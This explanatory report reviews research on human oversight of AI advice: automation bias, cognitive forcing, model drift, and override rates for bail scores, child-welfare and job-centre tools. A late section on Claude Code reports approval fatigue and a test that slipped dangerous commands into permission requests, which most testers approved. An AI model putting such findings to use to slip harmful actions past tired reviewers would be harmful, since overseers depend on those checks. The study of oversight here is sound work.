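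Organisations may respond to overload by letting the AI decide more on its own. *Connectedness, Cognitive Load, and Human-AI Oversight in Cyber Operations* (2026) proposes software that handles more security alerts automatically when staff are overloaded. It warns that this could train staff to approve whatever alerts remain. It also proposes recording every hidden alert and having staff review a sample. It presents its central claim, that data on working conditions can predict when people will review less well, as an untested hypothesis.

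### Answering before the AI does

Making reviewers commit to their own answer first can weaken the influence of the AI's answer. This is a form of cognitive forcing, which adds a step that makes people think as they decide. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested three such steps on people who had to find the ingredient highest in carbohydrates in photographs of meals, aided by a simulated AI that was right 75 percent of the time. Some participants had to answer before seeing the AI's suggestion, some had to wait 30 seconds for it, and some had to click a button to see it.

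When the AI was wrong, people in these three groups found the right ingredient 27 percent of the time, compared with 8 percent for people who immediately saw the suggestion with an explanation and 49 percent for people with no AI. Forcing therefore recovered a little under half of the accuracy lost to wrong suggestions.

The three versions did not differ reliably, so the experiment does not show that answering first works better than the other two. Forcing also did not improve accuracy across all the meals, which was 57 percent with forcing and 56 percent with immediate suggestions. Participants probably rejected some good advice along with the bad. That loss would matter more with an AI that was wrong less than a quarter of the time.

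Swaroop and colleagues' later experiment tested answering first more directly. Under time pressure, people who answered first followed less of the bad advice but took about a third longer per puzzle. Without a timer, neither difference was significant. If answering first lengthened the lender's six-minute reviews by the same third, each officer would review 60 files a day instead of 80.

The lender could have reviewers answer before seeing the AI's answer only on difficult files. In an exploratory analysis, Swaroop and colleagues looked at the half of participants who relied most on bad advice. On hard puzzles with a timer, they scored 55 percent when they saw the AI's answer first and 70 percent when they answered first. On easy puzzles, answering first only slowed them down.

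Even so, answering first is only a partial remedy. Everyone in Hua and colleagues' experiment answered first, yet many still gave up a correct answer when the system contradicted them. People also dislike being slowed down. Buçinca and colleagues' participants gave the worst ratings to the forcing designs that most reduced overreliance, and *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) warns that too much disruption can increase mental load and reduce performance. A busy officer could also enter any first answer just to see the AI's.

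### Explanations and accountability

Explanations are meant to let reviewers see when the AI's reasoning is faulty. In Buçinca and colleagues' experiment, the display listed the ingredients the AI had recognised, so participants could have noticed that the one they were looking for was missing, but they rarely chose that ingredient. The researchers argue that people seldom examine each explanation and instead treat its presence as a sign that the system is competent. Checking an explanation also takes time, so hurried reviewers are especially likely to skip it.

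Results from volunteers and online workers may overstate automation bias. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found much weaker evidence of the bias, or none, in studies where experts did tasks that resembled their own work. It suggests that many other participants may have had no incentive to check the AI. But the bonus that Beck and colleagues offered changed almost nothing, perhaps because it was small and only a tenth of participants could win it. The doctors and radiologists in earlier experiments also followed wrong advice on tasks close to their work.

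Holding reviewers accountable for accuracy might give them a stronger reason to check. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* lists accountability among the factors that automation bias appears to vary with. But accountability could also backfire. In related experiments in *Raising the Stakes* (2025), people took longer over their decisions when the stakes were higher but tended to follow more of the AI's wrong advice, perhaps because they felt safer agreeing with it.

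In *AI Recommendations and Non-instrumental Image Concerns* (2025), people who worried about how they would look to others followed the AI's recommendations 4.5 percentage points less often, and their performance fell by 2.7 points. The AI was right 85 percent of the time, but by the paper's rough estimate, the answers they gave instead were right about 25 percent of the time.

Neither experiment tested having a supervisor sample files and check whether both the approvals and the overrides were right. These checks would at least not reward agreement or disagreement for its own sake. They would add little to the officer's time per file, unless they made her more careful, but someone senior would have to do them. When the lender is short of staff, that person may have to review new files instead.

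### A warning matched to the case

*Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, a randomised trial published in June 2026, tested a remedy that requires much less of the reviewer. Seventy-two physicians assessed six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1. Three of the recommendations contained deliberate, clinically significant errors. One group saw only the recommendations. The other also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark and, for each case, an accuracy rating and a traffic light. Three language models from different families supplied the ratings on which the light was based.

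Physicians who saw both of these cues scored 7.6 percentage points higher for diagnostic reasoning than those who saw neither (95 percent confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). The benchmark figure was meant to set their general expectations, and the light was meant to flag recommendations that needed a closer look. The trial can't show which cue helped, because no group saw only one. The score also measures reasoning as a whole, so a higher score doesn't necessarily mean that physicians caught more of the AI's errors.

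A traffic light takes a second to read, so it should remain useful under a heavier caseload more than written reasons or a forced first answer would, although the trial did not vary workload. It can't flag an error that all the other models share. If they all misread irregular income, the lender's officers would see a green light on files that needed attention, and might check them less carefully than they would with no light.

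### Can training make up for a heavier caseload?

None of these experiments compared trained and untrained reviewers under both light and heavy caseloads, so none directly tests whether a course on automation bias can compensate for halving the review team.

The West Point cadets are the most encouraging case, since a wrong AI misled them less than half as often as it misled the public. Both groups worked under the same time limit, so the comparison does not show whether the cadets' preparation protected them from the effects of haste. In Rosbach and colleagues' study, a ten-second limit raised the pathology experts' average reliance score from 0.48 to 0.54, roughly enough to cancel one step up in experience, such as from under five years to five to ten years.

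Courses on AI have a weaker record than experience. Akhtar (2025) reports in *Trust or Verify*, the trial's registration, that the physicians who did worse with flawed advice had been taught ways to evaluate a language model's output. Physicians in the nudge trial needed at least ten hours of instruction to take part, and the traffic light and benchmark figure still improved their scores. Buçinca and colleagues also cite research on medical diagnosis in which steps taken at the moment of decision improved accuracy more than education did.

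Training can help an officer use her six minutes better, for example by teaching her which documents to open first or which applicants the system tends to misjudge. But if a proper check still takes her nine minutes, she cannot do it on 80 files a day. To fully offset the cut, a course would have to let her do in six minutes what used to take twelve, and none of these experiments shows a course achieving that.

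## Experiments in which the AI gets worse while people are using it

If the lender's supplier releases a bad update overnight, the loan officers will bring their old habits to the new version. Whether they still catch the AI's errors depends partly on whether they notice the change. A few experiments test this by making the AI worse partway through a task.

### A heart-sound AI that fails in steps

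In *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics* (Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues, 2026), 30 physicians and 18 final-year medical students classified 40 recorded heart sounds as normal or abnormal with an AI's help. They all read beforehand that the AI had achieved 96 percent accuracy in validation. The researchers then set the AI's answers themselves so that it got steadily worse.

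| Recordings | AI's accuracy | Physicians' accuracy with the AI |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 10 | 90% | 81% |
| 11 to 20 | 60% | Above the AI's, below physicians' own unaided accuracy |
| 21 to 30 | 50% | Above the AI's, below physicians' own unaided accuracy |
| 31 to 40 | 0% | 58% |

In the last block, there were two possible answers and the AI's was always wrong, so the physicians' 58 percent accuracy means they caught 58 percent of the AI's errors, compared with the 50 percent expected from random guessing.

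Half of the physicians classified each sound before seeing the AI's answer, and these first answers measure unaided accuracy. This accuracy did not reliably fall over the four blocks, so tiredness and harder recordings probably explain little of the decline. The physicians did worse than the AI while it worked and worse than they would have done alone once it was failing. A hospital would have got better results by using only the AI at first and only the physicians later, but someone would have had to know when to switch.

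Afterwards, six of the 48 physicians (12.5 percent) mentioned without prompting that the AI had become less reliable. When the researchers asked explicitly about changes in the system, 18 (37.5 percent) said so. The second figure may overstate how many had noticed, because asking about changes implies that there were some.

Average trust in the AI fell only from 3.4 to 3.0 on a five-point scale. Physicians who answered first also became less confident in their unaided answers, though those answers were as accurate as before. Schlicker and colleagues tentatively suggest that the advertised 96 percent led physicians to doubt themselves when they and the AI disagreed.

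Answering first, which reduced reliance on bad advice in some earlier experiments, did not help here. In the last block, physicians who answered first were right 52 percent of the time, compared with 65 percent for those who saw the AI's answer first. The two groups' results followed significantly different patterns over the four blocks. But scores varied so much among the 24 physicians in each group that a gap as large as the one in the last block would occur by chance a little under one time in ten. The result is a reason to doubt that answering first protects against a failing AI, but it is weak evidence that answering first does harm.

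Physicians could see a chart of each heart sound while they listened to it, and in the last block of ten recordings the researchers also paired each sound with a chart from a different recording. They meant this as an extra sign of a serious malfunction, but it makes the 58 percent harder to interpret. Schlicker and colleagues accept that they cannot separate the effect of the mismatch from that of the AI's wrong answers. The mismatch probably did not cause most of the drop, because it was also present when physicians gave their unaided answers, which stayed about as accurate as before.

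The researchers list other limits too. The physicians had no patient to examine and no other clinical information, and the AI always declined in the same order, which may have affected the results. The researchers also expect tiredness, time pressure and competing demands to make oversight harder in a real clinic.

### Large drops, small drops and slow ones

In a chess experiment, players' moves got worse when the AI's advice did. Liu (2026), in *Measuring Human Resilience to Unreliable AI Assistance*, reanalysed data from the experiment, in which the AI's share of good suggestions fell from 80 to 20 percent after the twentieth of 30 trials. The players' share of good moves fell from 70 percent before the change to 21 percent over the next five trials, close to the AI's own rate, then recovered to 33 percent over the last five. Their first choices, made without the AI, showed no comparable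 drop. Only 4 of the 48 players in this analysis got back to 90 percent of their earlier level, though they had just ten trials in which to recover.

The size of the drop affects how many people adjust. In *How do humans learn about the reliability of automation?*, Strickland, Farrell and colleagues (2024) reanalysed experiments in which students classified ships with an automated adviser. After every ship, the students saw the correct answer and estimated the chance that the adviser's next answer would be right. On average, their estimates followed the adviser's real reliability, but with a lag.

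In one experiment the adviser's reliability fell without warning from 90 percent to 30, 50 or 70 percent for 40 ships. Strickland and colleagues then tested which model of learning best described each student's estimates. Among students with a clear result, a model with no learning fitted best for 4 percent of those who faced the fall to 30 percent, 26 percent of those who faced the fall to 50, and 47 percent of those who faced the fall to 70. Nearly half of this last group therefore showed no clear sign of learning, even though the adviser's error rate had tripled and they saw the right answer every time.

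*The Influence of Performance Feedback on Trust and Self-Confidence* (Holland and Neyedli, 2025) tested a more gradual decline. Eighty online workers judged whether images contained more orange or more blue pixels, with help from an automated assistant. For one group, the assistant's reliability fell from 100 to 50 percent in steps of ten points over 300 images. For the other, it rose from 50 to 100 percent in the same steps. Participants learned the correct answer after each image, but their trust did not follow the assistant's reliability in either group. Their accuracy did follow it, which suggests that they kept relying on the assistant. Those who started with the perfect assistant trusted it more throughout, and their accuracy depended more on its reliability.

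These drops in accuracy are still much steeper than most drift would cause. Suppose the error rate of the lender's AI rises from 4 percent to 6. An officer with 40 files a day would then get an average of 2.4 wrong recommendations a day instead of 1.6. In practice she learns the right answer to few of the files and keeps no tally. Even if she learned every answer and kept a tally, she would need about 850 files, roughly a month's work, for an 80 percent chance of distinguishing the change from bad luck.

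The experiments in which the AI gets worse abruptly are a fair model of a faulty update or a broken data feed. Hatherley (2025), in *A moving target in AI-assisted decision-making*, gives the example of a hospital that replaces its records software, so that the same information reaches a diagnostic AI in a different format. That change could happen overnight. Slow changes in who the patients or borrowers are cause a different kind of drift. It does less damage per day than an AI that is always wrong, but it can continue for months, and the results with small drops suggest that fewer people would notice.

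Staff in a real workplace have some advantages over the people in these experiments. They can compare notes with colleagues, they hear complaints, and they may spot a run of similar mistakes that an error count would not show. None of the experiments tested how much these advantages help.

### Seeing the outcomes and still believing the AI

*Doctors vs. Algorithms* (Vinas, Blanco and Matute, 2026) tested whether doctors learn that an AI is wrong when they see the consequences of their decisions, in the experiments with wrongly classified patients mentioned earlier. The AI was wrong from the start, so the experiments didn't test whether doctors notice a change. Each doctor saw 60 fictitious patients with an invented disease. An AI had labelled 30 as highly sensitive to a new drug and 30 as less sensitive. The doctor decided whether to give each patient the drug and immediately saw whether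 the patient recovered. The labels didn't predict who would benefit, because the drug worked equally well, or equally badly, for both groups.

| | Given the drug: "high" label | Given the drug: "low" label | Rated effectiveness: "high" label | Rated effectiveness: "low" label | True effectiveness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experiment 1 (105 doctors) | 89% | 56% | 69.5 | 51 | 50 |
| Experiment 2 (118 doctors) | 78% | 37% | 67.6 | 47.2 | 0 |

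In the first experiment, 70 percent of patients recovered with the drug and 20 percent without it. In the second, 70 percent recovered either way. The labels had a large effect on who got the drug (d = 0.91 and 0.95, where researchers usually call 0.8 large) and a smaller effect on the ratings of effectiveness (d = 0.70 and 0.69).

The doctors' own choices limited what they could learn. In the first experiment, doctors treated an average of about 27 of the 30 "highly sensitive" patients, so they saw how only three fared without the drug. They left about 13 of the "less sensitive" patients untreated, and treating them would have produced six or seven more recoveries. Loan officers similarly don't see whether the applicants they refuse would have repaid.

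The experiments had no separate control group of doctors working without labels or with correct ones. Vinas and colleagues compared how each doctor treated the two kinds of patient, and the only outside comparison is the team's earlier study of lay people. The results of the second experiment should therefore not all be attributed to the AI. People tend to credit a useless treatment when most patients recover anyway, and the doctors rated the treatment at 47 out of 100 even for patients whom the AI had labelled less sensitive. The labels account for the 20-point difference between the two ratings, but not necessarily for the rest of the doctors' belief in the treatment.

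*Doctors vs. Algorithms* also discusses a more charitable reading. The doctors knew nothing about the disease, and their profession trains them to follow established classifications unless they have a strong reason not to, so deferring to the labels at first was sensible. The ratings they gave after 60 patients are harder to defend, because by then they had evidence of their own.

Clearer feedback helps people learn whether to trust an AI. In Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, people discussed reasoning questions with a chatbot that argued for an assigned answer. Those who saw the correct answer after each conversation learned quickly. A chatbot that had been right persuaded them 67 percent of the time, compared with 21 percent for one that had been wrong. Without that feedback, the figures were 38 and 48 percent respectively,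 so people could not tell the two chatbots apart.

Reviewers who are shown the correct answer learn at once whether the chatbot was right, but a single patient's recovery is very weak evidence, because some patients recover whatever the doctor does. Most reviewers get only this weaker kind of feedback, or none. They may still react when the AI contradicts something they are sure of, but the reaction seems to be small. In *Learning from an Unknown DGP* (2026), people changed their estimates on the next task in 10.7 percent of cases after such an obvious mistake, compared with 22 percent otherwise. Most of that difference disappeared after adjustment for the person, the round and the recommendation.

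### When a more accurate AI leads to worse decisions

An update can weaken human review even if it improves the AI. Reviewers learn where a system often fails and concentrate on those cases, and an update can make that knowledge out of date. *A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams* (Bansal, Nushi and colleagues, 2019) demonstrated this with a game in which online workers decided whether boxes were defective. An AI called Marvin gave answers that were right 80 percent of the time. Accepting a right answer earned 4 cents, accepting a wrong one cost 16, and working out the answer without Marvin earned nothing. A player who always accepted would break even on average, so players could make money only by learning which boxes Marvin got wrong, such as blue squares.

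After 75 of the 150 boxes, Marvin's accuracy rose to 85 percent. For some players, the updated Marvin made mistakes only on some of the boxes it had got wrong before, such as small blue squares, and their scores improved. For others, it began to get boxes wrong that it had previously got right. Their scores fell below those of players who had kept the less accurate version, and recovered only as they learned the new pattern of errors. Players saw the result of every choice, which made relearning far easier than it would be for a loan officer.

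To illustrate the effect with the lender's own figures, suppose that 10,000 files include 1,000 from applicants with irregular income (type A) and 1,000 joint applications (type B). All 400 of the old AI's errors are in type A. Officers know this, so they read type A files closely, catch 75 percent of the errors there and wrongly change 5 percent of the correct recommendations. They skim everything else, catching 10 percent of any errors and changing no correct recommendations. An update then fixes the fault in type A but introduces 300 errors in type B, and nobody tells the officers.

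| | Old AI | New AI, officers still check type A | New AI, officers check type B |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI errors | 400 | 300 | 300 |
| Errors caught | 300 | 30 | 225 |
| Errors missed | 100 | 270 | 75 |
| Correct recommendations spoiled | 30 | 50 | 35 |
| Wrong final decisions | 130 | 320 | 110 |

The AI makes 100 fewer errors, but wrong decisions rise from 130 to 320, which is more than the 300 the new AI would make with no review. The officers are as skilled and careful as before. Overrides fall from 330 to 80, which a manager could easily take as a sign that the update succeeded. If the lender shifts the officers' attention to joint applications, wrong decisions drop to 110, fewer than the 130 before the update.

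Bansal and colleagues proposed a compatibility score, the share of cases the old model got right that the new one also gets right. For one type of credit-risk model, the score was only 66 percent after the training data grew from 200 examples to 5,000, even though the new model was better overall. Routine updates should usually score higher because they add proportionally less data. But even a high score offers limited reassurance. In the lender's example it would be 97 percent, and every error would still be where the officers weren't looking for one. Developers can train a model to avoid new errors, as Bansal and colleagues did, though pushing this far reduces accuracy.

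An officer who does notice a difference may not know how to interpret it. Hatherley uses the term "update opacity" for cases where users cannot understand how or why an update has changed a system's behaviour. Suppose the AI recommends refusing an applicant, but the officer remembers it recommending approval for a very similar one. The newer recommendation is not necessarily better, and she cannot find out why the two differ.

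### Telling reviewers what has changed

Since reviewers often miss even large changes, an organisation has to tell them when the AI changes and retrain them on its new faults. A notice alone is unlikely to be enough, because people tend to assume that an update is an improvement. Solomon, Amir and Ben-Porat (2025), in *Assessing Policy Updates*, asked people to correct a software agent that moved around a grid collecting coloured balls, then to judge whether its updated version was better. People judged more accurately when they watched the old and new versions side by side on the board where their scores differed most. The comparison was especially helpful when the update had made the agent worse.

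The lender could do something similar by running a few hundred old applications through both versions and giving officers the ones where the two disagree. In the example above, that would point officers to irregular incomes and joint applications.

General training is less promising. Liu also reanalysed an experiment in which a tutorial helped people judge their own performance on logic problems more accurately, but did not make them noticeably better at reaching the right answer when the AI misled them. Making reviewers more suspicious may also have its usual drawback. In another of the datasets, people who did better when an AI gave wrong answers about art tended to do worse when it was right.

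None of these experiments compared reviewers who had practised on a system's new errors with reviewers who had heard nothing about them. There is good evidence that people fail to notice changes, but much less evidence about how fully retraining makes up for this failure.

The lender may also not know that there is a change to report. *AI Assurance* (2026), a practitioner's guide to testing, warns that providers sometimes update the models they host without publishing a list of changes, and drift happens without any announcement. Schlicker and colleagues think hospitals and developers, who can track results across many patients, may be better placed to detect a malfunction than a hurried physician.

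However, they would need to check the AI against known correct answers. In *The Silent Cost of Conversation History in LLM Reasoning* (2026), language models' replies scored higher on automatic measures of quality while the models' accuracy fell. The replies became more alike and stayed coherent, so an alarm triggered by a drop in those scores would not have gone off.

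## Records from deployed systems: how often people override

In most of the experiments above, people accepted wrong advice more often than they should have. Workplace records show a much wider range of behaviour. Child welfare staff in Pennsylvania went against about a third of their tool's strongest recommendations, while advisers in Polish job centres changed fewer than one result in a hundred.

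Experiments count how often people accept advice that the researchers know to be wrong, while workplace records usually count how often people disagree with the system, whether or not the system is right. A high override rate at work therefore doesn't refute the experiments. Interpreting that rate requires knowing what the reviewers would have decided without the system and how difficult or risky it was for them to disagree.

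### A bail score that the judge saw in half the cases

The best evidence on what reviewers would have decided without a recommendation comes from the first randomised trial of a risk score in real court decisions, held in Dane County, Wisconsin. Soon after an arrest, a judge there either releases the person on a signature bond, which is a signed promise to return to court, or demands cash bail. The Public Safety Assessment (PSA) uses the person's age and criminal record to score the risk that they will miss court or commit a new crime. A second formula turns the scores into a recommendation for a signature bond or cash bail.

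In the trial described in *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (Imai, Jiang and colleagues, 2020), court staff calculated the score for every case but gave it to the judge only if the case number was even. The judge was free to ignore it. In every case the judge had a police officer's sworn account of the arrest, and lawyers sometimes added information about the person's job, family or past.

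Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2024), in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, analysed 1,891 cases from the trial's interim data. The percentages below are calculated from their counts.

| | Judge did not see the recommendation (943 cases) | Judge saw it (948 cases) |
|---|---|---|
| Decision differed from the recommendation | 30.1% | 24.5% |
| Differed when the recommendation was cash bail | 57% | 48% |
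| Differed when it was a signature bond | 15% | 11% |
| Signature bonds granted | 705 | 705 |

The judge agreed with the recommendation in 75.5 percent of cases after seeing it and in 69.9 percent of cases without seeing it, so seeing it raised agreement by only 5.6 percentage points (standard error 2.0). Someone who had only the 75.5 percent figure might think the judge was following the score in three out of four cases. The number of signature bonds did not change, so any effect was on who got one.

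In the trial's own counts, the decisions of judges who had not seen the recommendations matched them 70 percent of the time. *Man and Machine* (Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, 2026), a review of research on AI in the courts, instead gives 70 percent as the rate at which judges who saw the recommendations followed them.

Ben-Michael and colleagues found no significant difference in the accuracy of the judge's decisions with and without the recommendation, whether they looked at missed court dates, new crimes or new violent crimes. They could not measure the error rates directly, because nobody can observe how a person who had to post cash bail would have behaved on a signature bond. But because cases were assigned at random, both groups should contain about the same share of people who would behave well if released. If the judge gives signature bonds to fewer of these people in one group, correspondingly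 more of them must be getting cash bail unnecessarily. The researchers could therefore estimate the difference between the two groups' error rates without knowing either rate. They also found no sign that the recommendations helped the judge choose the right ones to override.

Ben-Michael and colleagues estimate that following every recommendation would have led to substantially more unnecessary cash bail than the judge's own decisions did. The judge rejected nearly half of the cash bail recommendations, and a court administrator who responded by pressing for more compliance would probably have done harm.

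The trial covers one county, and the published analysis uses only the first year of cases. The same judge decided cases with and without scores, so what the judge learned from the scores may have influenced decisions in the cases without them, which would make the measured effect too small. The PSA is also a short points formula printed on paper, and fluent arguments from a language model for its recommendation could have more influence.

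Dyevre and Shahvaroughi conclude that evidence like this should calm fears that such tools cause automation bias. The evidence does show that the judge did not simply defer to the score. But the average effect would also be zero if the score had corrected some decisions and introduced errors into as many others, and automation bias concerns those errors.

### Judges who could ignore the score

Judges elsewhere depart from scores even more often. In Virginia, a tool identifies convicted people whom judges could safely divert from prison or jail. The median judge diverted only about 40 percent of those it recommended, according to the American Constitution Society (2018). *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans* (Stevenson and Doleac, 2019) found that the scores still influenced Virginia's judges, who gave longer sentences to people with higher scores and shorter ones to people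 with lower scores. A tool can therefore change decisions even if judges reject most of its recommendations. The Virginia scores' influence faded over time, according to Dyevre and Shahvaroughi.

In 2011, a Kentucky law required judges to consider a risk score when setting bail and made release without cash bail the default for people rated as low or moderate risk. Judges could still depart from the default. The Intercept (2020) reports that more than half of the initial benefit had disappeared by the beginning of 2016. Nobody oversaw how judges used the scores, and there was no penalty for ignoring them.

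In terms of the earlier model, overriding the score put almost no burden on Kentucky's judges, and the law's effect wore off. Algorithm aversion is only one possible explanation. The judges may also have learned from cases in which the score was wrong, gone back to old habits, or worried about criticism if someone they released committed a crime. Any of these would lower the rate of adherence, but only learning from the score's errors would be a good reason for it.

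A 2019 study by Alex Albright found that Kentucky judges overrode low and moderate scores more often for Black defendants than for white ones (summarised in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020). Judges in whiter counties also followed the recommendations more often. Stevenson told The Intercept that judges interpreted a moderate score as low risk if the defendant was white and as a sign of higher risk if the defendant was Black. Kentucky's overall override rate does not show these differences. A lender with an ordinary override rate could have the same problem, and would find it only by counting overrides separately for each group of applicants and in each direction.

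The quality of overrides varies between judges too. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi describe a study of 62 judges by Angelova and colleagues. Some judges used information the algorithm lacked to make better decisions when they overrode it, while others had such information but made worse decisions. The first group was less likely to release people whose cases involved aggravating circumstances or violent charges. The second group was more likely to jail people with an address in another state, although this is a weak predictor of misconduct before trial.

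### A child welfare tool that showed the wrong scores

Courts rarely provide a clear case of a wrong recommendation, but a faulty tool in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, produced many. Staff on the county's child welfare hotline decide whether a call about possible abuse or neglect needs an investigation. In August 2016 the county gave them the tool, which uses public records to score each case from 1 to 20. For some time it calculated some scores wrongly, mainly because its database queries returned zeros for information that existed. The county disclosed the fault, and De-Arteaga and colleagues later compared the scores staff had seen with the ones they should have seen.

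When the county's tool put a child's risk of removal from home in the highest range, 18 or more, it labelled the case a "mandatory" investigation. Staff needed a supervisor's approval to close such a case without investigating. Staff and their supervisors overrode 34 percent of all mandatory labels this way, and 43 percent of those shown by mistake.

The gap between 34 and 43 percent suggests that staff could partly tell when the label was wrong. They still investigated more than half of the wrongly labelled cases, but the label may not have misled them in all of these. Staff investigated about 45 percent of all calls in the study both before and after the tool arrived, so they would have investigated many of the wrongly labelled cases without it. "Wrong" here means only that the tool had miscalculated its own score, and a family with a correct score of 15 may still need a visit.

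Staff did better when the score was too low. Among cases that showed a score between 11 and 15, they investigated almost 60 percent of those whose score was too low and about 30 percent of the rest. Investigators then offered services in more than half of the underestimated cases referred to them, compared with 15 percent of the others. Among cases that should have had the mandatory label, staff investigated about the same share whatever score they saw, even when it was more than 12 points too low. Staff avoided errors of omission much better than the radiologists did when an AI missed a cancer.

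De-Arteaga and colleagues suggest several reasons, though they could not test them separately. Staff could still open the original records and see a family's history even when the tool had counted it as zero. They had also learned to make these decisions before the tool existed. The tool gave only a number, without a summary that might have discouraged them from looking further. The researchers ask whether people hired after the tool's arrival would do as well, which can't be determined from the county's data. A lender that replaced its experienced officers would lose the kind of experience that may have protected Allegheny's families.

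Staff overrode a third of the labels even though they needed a supervisor's approval to do so. Perhaps supervisors usually agreed. Staff also had a practical reason to override, because agreeing with the label meant more work and the county investigated about as many cases as its resources allowed. At the lender, accepting the AI's answer saves work, so the same approval rule could discourage overrides much more.

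The effect of the rule on its own is unknown because the score, the label and the rule were introduced together. Before the tool, staff investigated 58 percent of the cases that would have had a mandatory label, and afterwards 71 percent. The 34 percent includes only overrides that went through. If a supervisor refused a request, or a worker considered asking but didn't, the case counts as agreement with the tool.

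### Why judges and hotline staff defer less than people in experiments

The kind of task probably explains part of the difference. De-Arteaga and colleagues point out that research on automation bias has mostly used diagnostic tasks, where the answer is already a fact, such as whether a scan shows a tumour. Research on algorithm aversion has mostly used forecasts of what people will do. Nobody can make such forecasts reliably, so reviewers regularly see the algorithm fail and may feel their own judgement is as good.

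A forecasting experiment by Grgić-Hlača and colleagues, cited by Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, supports this. Participants predicted whether defendants would reoffend, and changed their predictions in only 7 percent of cases after seeing an algorithm's advice. People can therefore be hard to sway on this task even in an experiment. A loan officer also makes a forecast when she judges whether someone will repay, so that part of her work is closer to a judge's than to a radiologist's. Checking whether the AI has read a payslip correctly is more like a radiologist's work.

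People at work also have aims that the system wasn't designed to serve. A judge passing sentence may agree that someone is low risk and still want to punish a serious crime. Hotline staff consider whether the county has recently investigated the same family. A judge or hotline worker may therefore have a sound reason to go against good advice, even though doing so would be a mistake in an experiment that rewards correct answers.

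Finally, judges are unusually independent. Unlike most reviewers of AI, including loan officers, they have no manager who can measure how many cases they close per hour or ask them to justify each departure from a score.

### Poland's job centres

According to early statistics, advisers at Poland's job centres changed only about 0.58 percent of the algorithm's results, or roughly 1 in 170. They changed so few mainly because they lacked time and feared their supervisors.

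The low rate does limit how many errors the advisers can have corrected. If the algorithm was wrong about one person in ten, they corrected at most 6 percent of its errors, and fewer if some of their changes were mistakes. If it was wrong about one person in a hundred, they could have corrected little more than half. They could have corrected them all only if it was wrong about as few as one person in 200. To find out which is closest to the truth, experienced advisers would need to reassess a sample of unchanged cases, with plenty of time and without seeing the original category.

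The advisers' reasons suggest that lack of time kept them from noticing some errors and fear kept them from correcting others. These problems need different remedies, because more staff would give advisers time to read the file but would not help an adviser whose manager forbids changes.

The scheme ended in 2019 because Poland's Constitutional Tribunal had ruled in 2018 that the rules on profiling data belonged in an act of parliament, not a ministerial regulation. The ruling did not require proof that the advisers' review was ineffective.

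### Approving or monitoring an AI agent

Software developers who use AI agents have more freedom than the Polish advisers because they can usually choose how closely to supervise the agent. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, edits files and runs commands. In early 2026, by default, it asked the user to approve each action. According to Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), users with fewer than 50 sessions turned these requests off completely in about 20 percent of sessions, while users with 750 sessions did so in over 40 percent.

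Experienced users also interrupted Claude more often, in about 9 percent of turns compared with 5 percent for new users (a turn is one stretch of work by the agent). Anthropic attributes this to a change in how people supervise. Users who approve every step rarely need to interrupt because they can refuse a bad one, but once they let the agent run, they have to watch it and step in.

Moving from approval to monitoring can therefore maintain or strengthen oversight. A developer who no longer has to approve fifty harmless commands may have more attention for a harmful one.

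The rise in interruptions is only weak evidence that this happened, because many interruptions are not overrides. In a sample of 500,000, users provided a correction or missing technical context in about a third. Another 17 percent happened because Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much, and in 7 percent the user already had enough help to continue alone. Anthropic adds that experienced users may take on harder tasks, which need more input. People who reach 750 sessions also liked the tool enough to keep using it, so they may have differed from other users from the start.

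Fewer interventions can also mean that the system has improved. Among Anthropic staff, the average number of interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3 between August and December 2025, while Claude's success rate on the hardest tasks doubled. Improvement seems the most likely explanation here, though Claude itself judged which tasks had succeeded.

### What happened when someone planted a dangerous command

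Users approved 97 percent of Claude Code's requests for permission, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026). Most of the requests were probably harmless, so this figure alone doesn't show that users had stopped reading them. Users rejected 39 percent of the plans Claude presented for approval, so they were willing to disagree with it, though rejecting a plan may often just mean asking for a different approach.

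Anthropic then tested the approvals with a planted error. A research company paid 1,053 professional testers to do a coding task and, once in each session, replaced the text of a permission request with a clearly dangerous command. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Only 143, or 13.6 percent, refused the command. The refusal rate was about 17 percent early in a session and about 5 percent after 50 or more requests.

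This kind of evidence, which the Polish figures lack, suggests that many of the approvals were passive. The testers had no projects of their own at risk, so real users may be more careful. But even if they caught three times as many dangerous commands, they would still miss most. The decline over a session fits the "approval fatigue" that Mitchell and colleagues warn about.

Anthropic has a commercial interest in these findings, which it used to justify a new default on several of its plans. Under this default, an automated check decides which actions go ahead, and the user no longer approves each one. In the same test, the check blocked 89 percent of the dangerous commands. A company that relied on its developers to approve commands could lose that review by keeping the default, without having decided to give it up.

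Even so, the test is weak evidence of how well people monitor, because nobody planted a dangerous command in a session that ran without approvals to see whether the user would interrupt in time. Interrupting also can't help once an irreversible action is complete. In its earlier study, Anthropic classed only 0.8 percent of agents' actions as irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer, but at that rate an agent that takes a thousand actions a day would take eight irreversible ones. A person can prevent harm from those actions only by reviewing them before they are carried out.

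Mitchell and colleagues give another reason to doubt that experienced users monitor well. They cite research in which experienced developers assumed that an agent would follow its plan and that code was correct if it passed its tests. A developer who supervises this way will interrupt when something looks wrong but miss errors that the tests don't catch. Software is also easier to check than most work, as Anthropic acknowledges. Developers can run code to see whether it works, but a loan officer can't test a refusal that way.

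Much less evidence comes from outside Anthropic. Its study cites 2025 research by Sarkar, who found that experienced developers were more likely to accept code written by an agent. This is consistent with the rise in automatic approval, but the reason could be either that experienced developers ask for better code or that they check it less.

### Telling a good system from a passive or blocked reviewer

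Suppose the lender's override rate falls from 4.3 to 2 percent in the year after it halves its team. The AI may have improved, the officers may have stopped checking, or their managers may have made overrides harder. Each explanation fits the lower rate, but other data would differ depending on which is true.

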